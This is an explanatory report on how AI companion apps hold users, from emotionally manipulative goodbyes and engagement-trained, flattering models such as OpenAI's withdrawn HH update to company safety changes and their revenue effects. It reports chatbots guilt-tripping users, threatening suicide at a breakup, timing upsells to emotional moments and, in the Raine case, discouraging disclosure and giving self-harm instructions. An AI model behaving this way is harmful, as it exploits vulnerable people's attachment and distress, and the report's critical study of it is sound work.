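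The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% of users replied politely, and some reassured the chatbot as they left. A company that only counts messages would record all of these replies, including complaints, as engagement.

In another experiment, 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before the goodbye. The hook worked about equally well after both. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. So a company may be able to keep users from leaving at almost any goodbye, not just at peak engagement. But 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is too short for real attachment to form, and the team tested only the hook at these two lengths. A needy reply may well have more effect on someone who has fallen in love with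 the character.

### Would customers leave?

If manipulative goodbyes drove customers away, companies would have a commercial reason to avoid them. To test this, the team showed 1,137 people a short exchange on an invented companion app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. The restraint and needy replies raised people's stated intention to quit by more than 20 points, and the demand for an answer raised it by about 15. The curiosity hook had no detectable effect, even though participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. So customers may not quit over the tactic that holds them longest. De Freitas also reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less drawn in by curiosity, so awareness of the manipulation could weaken the hook without making anyone cancel.

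Quitting was hypothetical in this experiment, and the readers had no history with the app or attachment to a character. An attached user might be more hurt by a plea to stay and less able to leave. The neutral farewell was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), and its score of 46 is high for a harmless reply. The hook might have looked worse compared with a warmer farewell.

The readers also saw the hook only once, while someone who gets it every night will learn that the "one more thing" is rarely worth hearing. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user who expects to be kept longer than she wants may stop opening the app.

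However, the chatbot's farewell did draw some backlash. After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of it on Reddit, where others called their own chatbots' goodbyes clingy or possessive.

The extra use is worth very little. At the advertising rate estimated earlier for Talkie, 82 seconds of use earns about a hundredth of a cent. If a company made 2 cents on each message, the hypothetical margin used earlier, the hook would bring in about 7 cents and the restraint reply less than 3. But the company risks losing a customer worth perhaps $50. The hook would lose money if it made more than one user in 740 cancel, and the restraint reply if it made more than one in 1,800 cancel. Coercion is therefore probably bad business even under the pricing that rewards it most, unless it also makes people come back more often. The experiments were too short to test this.

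### Where the replies come from

None of this proves that companies designed the manipulative goodbyes. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the testers picked popular characters at random, and a character can be possessive because another user wrote it that way. Language models may also be imitating fiction, where lovers' goodbyes are usually dramatic. And the mix of tactics in the audit doesn't look like the result of careful testing, unless the apps' own users react very differently from paid participants. Needy replies were more common than curiosity hooks, although in the experiments they held people for less than half as long and put them off far more.

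Training a chatbot for engagement could produce manipulative replies without anyone writing them. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai trained an early chatbot to retain users. The chatbot generated several possible replies, and the system rejected those that a second model scored low. Chai trained the second model on labels gathered automatically from users' behaviour. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, the method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

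That result gives a company a good reason to pursue longer conversations, at least for new users. It also suggests how manipulation could arise. If the scoring model gives higher scores to replies that users answer, it should score any of the five manipulative lines above a friendly farewell, because users sent more messages in response to all five.

Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that produced any. The company may have changed its methods in the two years between its paper and the audit, or the training may have had little influence on goodbyes. Chai's result therefore gives little support to the idea that training for retention causes these replies.

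Daily conversation with an AI companion isn't always hard to give up. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. However, the researchers assigned people to use the companion, and those who seek one out may respond differently.

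### Arguments and breakups

The best account of what happens inside long relationships with chatbots is a small study, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats.

Several of the excerpts and stories come from emotional high points. A 19-year-old man who used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, told his companion that he felt down and then that her words had helped. The conversation could have ended naturally there, but the reply prompted him to say more about how he felt. A 24-year-old who used ChatGPT complained that he was tired of studying. The reply shifted to a worry that he would stop talking to his companion once his life improved, and he began reassuring the companion.

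In the most alarming case, a Character.AI companion sent messages threatening suicide when a 21-year-old woman tried to break up with it. Another user had created the character, based on a mentally ill man from a book, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from a decision by the company. The woman told the researchers that she was afraid to try another AI relationship, so the threat was also bad for business.

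Some participants linked arguments like these to how the apps make money, though the study gives details of only one case. A 23-year-old woman said that her companion on an app called BIMOBIMO would block her angrily during arguments and she would have to win him back. The app gave her a fixed number of free messages a day, and she said that "when you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast". At the three messages a minute assumed earlier, ten free messages would last just over three minutes. The company may not have planned the arguments, but it makes money from them through its pricing.

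Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions are designed to hold on to their users. They coin the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interfaces that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They document the chatbots' behaviour well for their 16 participants, but their claim about design is an inference from what the chatbots wrote. Six participants used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, whose companies earn little or nothing directly from each additional message. Chatbots could end on a question because they were trained to seem attentive, whatever the pricing.

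The sample is also unusual because the researchers recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote, and approached some people who had posted publicly about their relationships. Participants chose which excerpts to share. Ten of the 16 were still in the relationship, and one said that his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid.

### Selling at the emotional peak

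Under most pricing plans, a company earns little by keeping an upset user talking to its chatbot, but it could earn much more by selling her a subscription while she is upset. In January 2025, three advocacy groups accused Replika of a similar practice in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. According to *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025), the complaint alleges that Replika's bots send messages about upgrading to the premium version during especially emotional or sexually charged parts of a conversation. The complaint also describes blurred "romantic" images that, when clicked, lead to an offer of the premium version. Replika did not respond to requests for comment.

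Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups that filed the complaint, summarized it in *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025). The summary focuses on misleading advertisements and emotional dependence. It mentions financial harm but not when sales messages appear.

The timing allegation could be true without Replika measuring anyone's emotions. If the premium version unlocks romantic content, a simple content trigger would be enough to make sales messages appear when conversations turn romantic. To show that the company targets arousal, the groups would need to compare how often the messages appear in charged conversations and in ordinary ones of the same length.

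Other evidence makes it plausible that Replika mixes affection with selling. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that Replika shows the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens, and that the avatar responds warmly when the user buys something for it. In *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika reviews, some users described the chatbot's affection, combined with seductive marketing, as a ploy to sell the premium plan. Reviews overrepresent people with complaints, so they can't show how common this experience is or how many users were happy with the plan they bought.

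No public data show that spending on companion apps rises with arousal. De Freitas's experiments measured time and messages, and the participants weren't customers. In the first experiment, the researchers paid them for the extra minutes without telling them beforehand. Chai's published results cover conversation length and retention. The woman on BIMOBIMO gave a plausible account of how emotion can lead to payment, but a handful of interviews can't establish how many users this happens to.

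Purchase records matched with conversations would help, but they could still be misleading because people in emotional exchanges send more messages and reach the paywall sooner. They might buy more often even if emotion had no effect on their willingness to pay. A company could isolate the effect of emotion by showing the same offer at randomly chosen calm and emotional moments and comparing how often people accept it.

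Companion companies may already have run such tests. In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered several of them to explain how they "monetize user engagement". But the commission can publish confidential answers only in aggregate or anonymous form, so the public may never see the figures for any one app.

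## What happened when chatbot companies added safety interventions?

Replika, OpenAI and Character.AI have each restricted or toned down a chatbot that some of their users loved, and all three faced public anger as a result. None appears to have published a randomised test of how the change affected use or revenue. The available evidence compares results before and after the changes, and the companies often changed other things at about the same time.

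### Replika removes erotic roleplay

At the start of 2023, Replika users who paid an annual fee of about $70 could unlock "erotic roleplay" features with their AI companion, including "spicy selfies", according to The Conversation. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority considered the app a risk to children and emotionally vulnerable people, and objected that it didn't check users' ages. Luka faced a fine of up to €20 million if it disobeyed.

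Within days, Replika companions around the world stopped responding to sexual advances, and some replied with blunt requests to change the subject. Luka had not warned anyone. About a week later, the administrator of a Facebook group told members that the company had confirmed the end of erotic chat. In effect, Luka had added a guardrail triggered by sexual messages regardless of the user's state of mind, so it affected contented customers as much as distressed ones.

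Many users grieved. The AI Cemetery, an anonymous web page about failed AI products, describes people who felt that a partner had died and some who reported suicidal thoughts. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that after the update, customers saw their companion as no longer the same individual. This perception predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the new version than of the old one.

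If that is right, the cost of an intervention depends partly on whether the character stays the same. A forced break takes away more of a session than a change of tone does, but the user returns to the same companion. However, the study measured feelings and opinions, and a customer who thinks less of a product may keep paying for it.

A commercial change had upset Replika's users in much the same way a few years earlier, when the app still ran on OpenAI's language model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), includes an account from Steven Adler, who worked on safety research at OpenAI. He recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. So users may have grieved in 2023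 more because they lost a companion than because of safety measures as such.

In March 2023 Luka partly reversed its decision. Customers who had joined before February could go back to the earlier version of their companion, but newer users could not. Luka hasn't disclosed how many people cancelled between the two decisions, although some paying users reported refunds. The terms of the reversal suggest that Luka thought its losses were among existing customers, who had lost the feature and were the most likely to cancel. New customers had no attachment to the earlier version, so refusing them probably lost Luka some sign-ups but little goodwill.

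The maximum Italian fine was worth about 300,000 annual subscriptions, so Luka had a strong reason to act. But the order covered only Italian users, and it's unclear why Luka changed the app for everyone. The 2025 complaint to the FTC indicates that romance remained part of what Replika sells.

### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

OpenAI's trouble began with an update that made ChatGPT more engaging. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about it, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. In April 2025, OpenAI was choosing between several new versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and tested a handful on some users. Four employees said users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week was an important measure for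 the ChatGPT team.

The team responsible for the chatbot's tone also tried HH. According to an anonymous member, the team felt that something was off. HH was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway on Friday 25 April. Users immediately ridiculed its flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. OpenAI corroborated the main points in its own review, published that May. It wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, and that it had released the model because the evaluations and user tests looked good.

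Engineers who examined HH concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Chai's method of scoring replies by users' behaviour carries a similar risk. At OpenAI, however, the measure that favoured HH was return visits. The company openly tracks these but says it doesn't judge ChatGPT by time spent. That statement may be sincere, but a company that follows it could still release another model like HH, because flattery can bring people back without making any one session longer.

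No one knows whether HH would have kept its advantage. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been a small minority, and the company withdrew the update before anyone could measure how many users would leave over several months. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a product's engagement can keep rising until its users abandon it, and two days was too short a time to tell how close HH was to that point.

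The withdrawal also fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly described "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. An older model would have been safer, but choosing it would have sacrificed quality that ordinary users value, which is a different loss from fewer late-night conversations. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died, but they don't tie every case to a particular version.

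### Break reminders and long conversations

OpenAI's researchers had thought of break reminders before the HH episode. With a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they had run a month-long trial of 981 people, reported by Phang and colleagues, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account, the safety researchers wanted to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. The suggestion made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

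The colleagues had a point, because participants in the trial chose how long to talk, so the heaviest users may have been doing badly already. But even weak evidence might have justified trying a reminder that users can dismiss in a second. OpenAI introduced one at the start of August 2025. It doesn't appear to have published how many people press "Keep chatting", or whether those who stop come back less often.

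Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. Raine's case fits that description. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family about his plans, and in its last messages it gave him practical instructions.

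This weakness makes the form of a break important. If safety training loses its hold as a conversation grows, then a user who stops for the night and opens a new conversation the next day should get stronger protection. Someone who dismisses the reminder stays in the part of the conversation where protection is weakest. Dana's best option at 00:40 might be a fresh chat, which would cost OpenAI nothing. (ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats could reduce the benefit.)

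GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and challenged delusional ideas more often. OpenAI said an update in October made it better at recognising distress and calming a conversation. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. It was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, said it still couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards in long conversations.

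The MIT laboratory also found that GPT-5 still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. A company might leave this gap to protect its revenue, or because it had concentrated on suicide and psychosis, which are more urgent.

By late 2026 OpenAI had also introduced its safety notes and the Trusted Contact feature, which address slowly building danger without ending anybody's session.

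### The backlash over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users found the new model cold and said they had lost a friend, as Replika's customers had. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Both companies thus brought back the old personality for the customers whose cancellations would have cost them the most revenue.

In September 2025 OpenAI began rerouting sensitive messages to another model, as planned, and subscribers who had picked GPT-4o complained that they were paying for one model and getting another. They could continue the conversation, but the switch may have felt harsher than a pause to users attached to GPT-4o, because the replies suddenly came from an unfamiliar model.

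OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity among paying customers, because free users couldn't choose it. It still suggests that intense attachment to the model was rare by then.

The reaction to GPT-5 is poor evidence of how users respond to safety interventions. The new model differed from GPT-4o in tone, abilities and safety, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o the same day. A user who missed GPT-4o's jokes would have posted similar complaints to one who missed its willingness to indulge a delusion. The later routing of individual messages is better evidence, because GPT-4o remained available for other messages. To measure how rerouting affected cancellations, OpenAI would need to compare subscribers whose messages it rerouted with similar subscribers whose messages it did not.

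### Code Orange

In mid-October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could choose its personality, and the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite four employees with access to the company's internal messaging system. Turley reportedly wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI hasn't released either document. Wong described the company's aim as "healthy engagement" and said it looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT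 is useful.

A target for daily users doesn't contradict OpenAI's statements about time spent, since longer sessions don't raise the count. But it gives managers a reason to want a chatbot that people look forward to talking to, as people in the test did with HH.

Yet interventions for distressed or attached users are unlikely to have caused the shortfall. OpenAI had estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, were unusually attached to ChatGPT. If all of them used it daily and only a quarter of other users did, they would have made up about 0.6% of daily users. Losing all of them would have reduced daily users by roughly an eighth of the increase the memo sought. If GPT-5 really was failing to connect with users, most of those users would never have triggered a crisis guardrail. They may have found its manner dull, or preferred a competitor's product.

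OpenAI could therefore have made everyday conversation warmer while keeping firm safeguards for people in danger. Letting users pick a personality and rerouting only sensitive messages roughly does this. But a warmer chatbot could also encourage the slow build-up of reliance that Vecchione and colleagues worry about.

ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by the end of August 2026, at least a quarter more than at the time of the memo. OpenAI improved its models and expanded into new markets over those months, so the growth can't be credited to its safety work. But break reminders, rerouting and crisis referrals evidently didn't drive people away in large numbers. A total that large wouldn't show a loss among the users these measures interrupted.

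### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for teenagers

Character.AI lets users create characters and talk to them, and it was popular with children from the start. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had taken his own life after months of intimate conversations with its characters. Shortly afterwards, reporters at Futurism told one character that they wanted human help. It took offence and discouraged them from contacting a suicide hotline (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). A crisis guardrail that only showed a banner would not have stopped the character from contradicting it.

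Character.AI added safety features, including notifications of how long users had been on the platform. Dataconomy reported a noticeable decline in under-18 users afterward. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, attributed the decline to how the app had evolved, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Some teenagers may also have claimed to be older.

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours a day, then gradually lower the limit, and would introduce age checks. Sherwood News reported that some of the heaviest teenage users got several extra weeks of hour-long chats to "help minimize disruption". These users, who perhaps had the most to gain from protection, therefore kept their access longest. After what happened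 at Replika, though, a gradual withdrawal was probably more humane. Teenagers could still use the characters in games, videos and stories, so the company ended one kind of use without giving up these users entirely.

The company's finances became public a year later, when it filed for bankruptcy. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reviewed the sworn declaration of Colin Adams, the company's new chief executive. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports more figures from the declaration. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* gives annualised revenue of about $30 million, or $2.5 million a month, for the period before the ban.

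| | Before the ban | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | about 20 million | about 12 million |
| Total revenue per month | about $2.5 million (mid-2025) | $5.3 million (August 2026) |
| Advertising revenue per month | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million (August 2026) |
| Revenue per monthly user | about 13 cents | about 44 cents |
| Computing costs per month | $10 million (2025 average) | $7 million (January–August 2026 average) |

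Revenue roughly doubled while the number of users fell by about 40%. The fall is uncertain because Adams didn't say when the company counted its 12 million users, and the older figure may have used another definition. The Kentucky Attorney General wrote in a complaint against Character.AI that its website drew over 180 million people a month before the ban. That figure must refer to visits, because the number of users in the same complaint is about 20 million.

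The ban can't directly explain most of the lost users. According to eWeek, about 10% of the 20 million users, or 2 million people, were under 18, but the total fell by 8 million. The ban's full effect would be larger if many teenagers had registered as adults, or if adults left because they didn't want to prove their age.

Character.AI gave its adult users several other reasons to leave. In 2026, 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* described a revolt on Reddit against heavier advertising, new filters, age checks, tighter usage limits for free users and the replacement of popular models with one that many users hated. One post was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess". This record doesn't show how many users left because of the guardrails and how many left because of the new model.

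Character.AI's usage limits interrupt people in mid-conversation, as a safety timer would, but the company had a financial motive for them. In August 2026, its advertising revenue was about 36% of what it had been spending on computing in an average month that year. Total revenue, including subscriptions, was about 76%. If most of the computing went into producing replies, an extra hour of chat from a free user lost the company money, which makes *m* negative in the decision rule. The company set the limits for people who weren't paying, who aren't necessarily the people at risk.

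Monthly subscription revenue rose in the meantime, from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. At the $10 monthly price that eWeek reported, the August figure is equivalent to about 280,000 subscribers, roughly twice the 139,000 that Rijo gives for December 2024. Subscribers, the customers who paid the most, therefore joined faster than they left in a period that included the ban, the age checks and the new filters. Adams credited the growth to increased marketing, among other efforts.

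### Did the ban ruin the company?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after it banned teenagers. Lost revenue from the ban probably explains little of the company's losses, which were $8–9 million a month when it filed. If minors, about a tenth of users, had brought in a proportional share of the $50 million a year that the company had been hoping for, they would have contributed about $420,000 a month, or one-twentieth of the monthly loss. They probably brought in less, since many teenagers can't pay for a subscription. The company had also been exploring a sale before it announced the ban.

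Character.ai's management blamed several causes. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that, by the company's own account, enormous legal costs contributed, but the business would have been unsustainable even without them. Rijo adds that lawsuits and regulators had scared off investors. For a company that loses money every month, investors' concerns can matter more than customers' complaints, and strong guardrails introduced in 2023 might have cost far less than the lawsuits and lost investment.

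The app survives for now. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction, subject to a court hearing later that month. The $24.7 million price is less than five months of the app's recent revenue and about $2 per monthly user. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that the investment firm Octave Advisors is backing the buyer, and that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block a sale because of children's chat records. State attorneys general had also told the court that any sale must deal with child safety and age checks. Whether the new owner keeps the ban may depend on the attorneys general.

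### Lawsuits, embarrassment or conscience

The timing suggests why the companies acted. Replika made its change days after the regulator's order. Character.AI's ban followed what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) called "a raft of lawsuits" and pressure from lawmakers. California had also just passed a law on chatbot safeguards, effective January 2026. Anand gave a different reason. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* quotes him telling The New York Times that chatbots "are not the way for entertainment" for teenagers. He may have believed it, but the company had waited a year after Garcia's lawsuit. Harrison Dupré calls its approach deeply reactive.

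OpenAI's record is more mixed. Ridicule from users, rather than a court, ended HH within a weekend. Reports of harm apparently prompted the break reminder, which came out before Raine's parents sued. About a week after the lawsuit, OpenAI announced a plan to reroute sensitive conversations, so soon that it had probably been working on the plan already. It has since supported SB 1119, a California measure on chatbots.

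Some of OpenAI's staff had been worried for years. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested the company's model in 2020 and found that it sometimes answered questions about suicide and eating disorders in disturbing detail. She told the reporters that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In June 2025 colleagues thanked Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, for his team's work on protecting vulnerable users, and some offered to help. But at least in the case of the break reminder, the staff who cared about these risks lacked the authority to put an idea into the product before the bad publicity arrived.

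Both companies that reversed a change did so for existing or paying adults, whereas Character.AI had not reopened its chats to minors by the time it filed for bankruptcy. Profit would explain this pattern, since attached adults buy subscriptions while teenagers mostly expose companies to lawsuits. The belief that adults should be free to choose their own companions and children should not would also explain it. Some OpenAI employees were already making this argument about Replika's adult users in 2020.

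## Does interrupting people at an emotional peak protect them?

Users' anger at Replika's and OpenAI's changes is poor evidence of whether those changes protected anyone. In the decision rule, protection is *e*, the fraction of serious harm that an intervention averts. If *e* is zero, interrupting Dana loses the company money and does nothing for her. A company that mainly wants to look responsible may still choose such an intervention if it barely reduces use, as a helpline number below an otherwise unchanged conversation does. A guardrail that loses little revenue must therefore also work to be evidence that safety and revenue are compatible.

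### The case for acting at once

At 01:50 Dana could be minutes from hurting herself, and a message delayed until morning could come too late.

People are also bad at predicting, when calm, what they will do when upset. Psychologists call this error the hot-cold empathy gap. If Dana resolves at noon to stop chatting by midnight, she probably underestimates how much she will want to go on. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, studied 318 posts about Character.AI by users who appeared to be between 13 and 17. Some had deleted the app in a moment of clarity and reinstalled it when they felt low. A bedtime limit that they could switch off would probably have failed in the same way. (The researchers searched for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so the posts don't show how common this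 is among teenagers in general.)

### Anger, rejection and narrowed attention

People who feel that someone is restricting their freedom often get angry and resist, which psychologists call reactance. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared several styles of chatbot feedback on people's decisions. Polite, indirect feedback provoked less anger and felt less like a threat to freedom than blunt feedback, but participants described it as boring. A very gentle break reminder may avoid a backlash partly because people hardly take it in.

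A refusal can also feel like rejection. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) is based on interviews with chatbot users and mental health professionals. One user felt shame when a guardrail first stopped her. Another became angry and sad, as though he were losing a friend. A professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

Yet the man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner. Anger in the moment is therefore an unreliable sign that an intervention was wrong. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, though, so the advice was easier for him to follow than it would be for many others.

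How a system intervenes may matter as much as when. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. One paying customer said that ChatGPT's switch to a safety system felt like punishment, because the tone changed and a badge appeared under the reply. Another preferred the fixed warning banners in Google's Gemini, which didn't change the conversation's tone. Banners probably also reduce use the least, but users' preference for them doesn't show that they prevent harm.

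Distress can also narrow people's thinking, so they overlook help they would normally remember. The obvious person to call may be part of the problem. For Dana, "talk to someone you trust" may bring to mind the man who left her. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, about 40% of the 53 respondents had turned to a chatbot after a distressing event involving someone else. One said her boyfriend was both her only support and the person she was having problems with. Over half had never tried a helpline.

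### Vulnerable or receptive

Health app researchers study just-in-time interventions, which use changing information about a person to decide when to offer support. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* distinguishes vulnerability, when someone is susceptible to harm, from receptivity, when they are able and willing to take in support and use it. A classifier that detects distress measures vulnerability at best. Dana may be highly vulnerable at 01:15 but not receptive to support.

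*Just-in-Time Adaptive Mechanisms of Popular Mobile Apps for Individuals With Depression* found that most of the measurements available to depression apps could help detect vulnerability but not receptivity. Evidence that well-timed support improves health is thin. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change* reviewed 62 just-in-time interventions and found that 71% of the studies aimed to test whether the intervention was feasible, acceptable or usable.

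One small trial did vary the trigger at random. Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, followed 25 people in Switzerland who were seeking psychotherapy. Their phones asked them about their mood six times a day. Each time, the software randomly picked one of four rules for prompting them to contact a friend or relative:

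- prompt if any distress score passed a fixed threshold
- prompt if a score was unusually high for that person
- prompt if the person said that talking to someone would help right now
- never prompt

| Trigger | Prompts sent | Share followed | Prompts followed | Prompts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 221 | 23% | 51 | 170 |
| Unusual for that person | 110 | 22% | 24 | 86 |
| Stated need | 46 | 43% | 20 | 26 |

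The last two columns are estimates that apply each share to all the prompts, although participants didn't report back on every one.

People followed prompts nearly twice as often when they had said they wanted to talk, and they rated those prompts as better timed. But the fixed threshold produced about two and a half times as many contacts in total because it triggered much more often. A company that wants to avoid annoying customers would prefer to ask about need, while a health service that wants more people to call their friends might prefer the threshold.

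Some people who said they wanted to talk would presumably have called someone anyway. Across all three triggers, participants sought slightly more support after a prompt than at similar moments when the software withheld one, but their distress didn't fall significantly more. The trial also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, and its mood surveys stopped at 8 p.m., so it didn't test anyone in Dana's position.

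A chatbot could easily ask users whether talking to someone would help, without needing a classifier. But people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to accept help, so a system that waited for users to say yes could miss those in most danger.

### What researchers have tested on chatbots

No published trial appears to have randomised when a chatbot interrupts a distressed user. The closest work tests detectors, scripted conversations and long breaks.

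In *SLIP & ETHICS*, Kim (2026) tested a system that could do nothing, check in gently or offer crisis resources. Ten people used it in a Korean journaling app for ten weeks. Interventions were active for 36 of their 68 diary entries. Of those 36, the system did nothing for 32, checked in after four and never offered crisis resources. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the check-ins helped. The system read each entry only after the user had submitted it, so it didn't interrupt anyone.

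Kim then fed the system 91 diary entries by five invented people. One of them slept two to four hours a night, spent recklessly and stopped taking medication while in high spirits. OpenAI's example of the sleepless man who thinks he is invincible involves the same kind of risk. The system didn't respond on any of the eight most dangerous days, because Kim had designed it not to treat high energy as an illness. After Kim added specific warning signs and a more capable model, the system flagged six of the eight days. It raised no false alarms over ten entries by a healthy person absorbed in a project.

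Better detection was slower and more expensive. Analysing one entry took 75 seconds and cost $0.045, compared with 3 seconds and $0.002 for the smallest model. Dana would have sent three or four more messages in 75 seconds. At three messages a minute, checking every message she sent between 00:40 and 01:50 would cost $9.45, far more than the 52 cents the company loses by interrupting her in the earlier example. Prices have probably fallen since, and a company could send only doubtful messages to the expensive model, but a cheaper check would first have to flag them. In Kim's test, every layer of detection missed a simulated user's wish that tomorrow morning wouldn't come, which is very close to what Dana writes at 01:50.

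When someone states suicidal thoughts openly, chatbots reliably refer them to help, but they differ in what they do if the person says no. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused up to ten referrals and then changed the subject to medieval history. In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help. The average number of refusals through which a chatbot kept recommending help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five cases where the study tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

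A referral that a chatbot drops after one "No thanks" hardly reduces how much people use it. Chatbots that gave up sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support, which could keep people talking. But profit isn't the only possible explanation for dropping the referral, since repeating a phone number to someone who has refused it may drive them away. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during the refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating it but hardly ever asked about safety once the subject had changed. The tests did not include the extra safeguards of consumer apps, so a banner like Anthropic's would not have appeared.

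Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it. That seems a missed opportunity, since some obstacles are specific. One user in *Beyond the Single Turn* avoided the American crisis line because she feared a visit from the police. If a user explained this, a chatbot could suggest a different service. But researchers haven't yet established which chatbot responses after a refusal make people more likely to get help.

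The best evidence that time away from chatbots can help comes from much longer breaks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and increased socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended. Emotional state didn't improve significantly.

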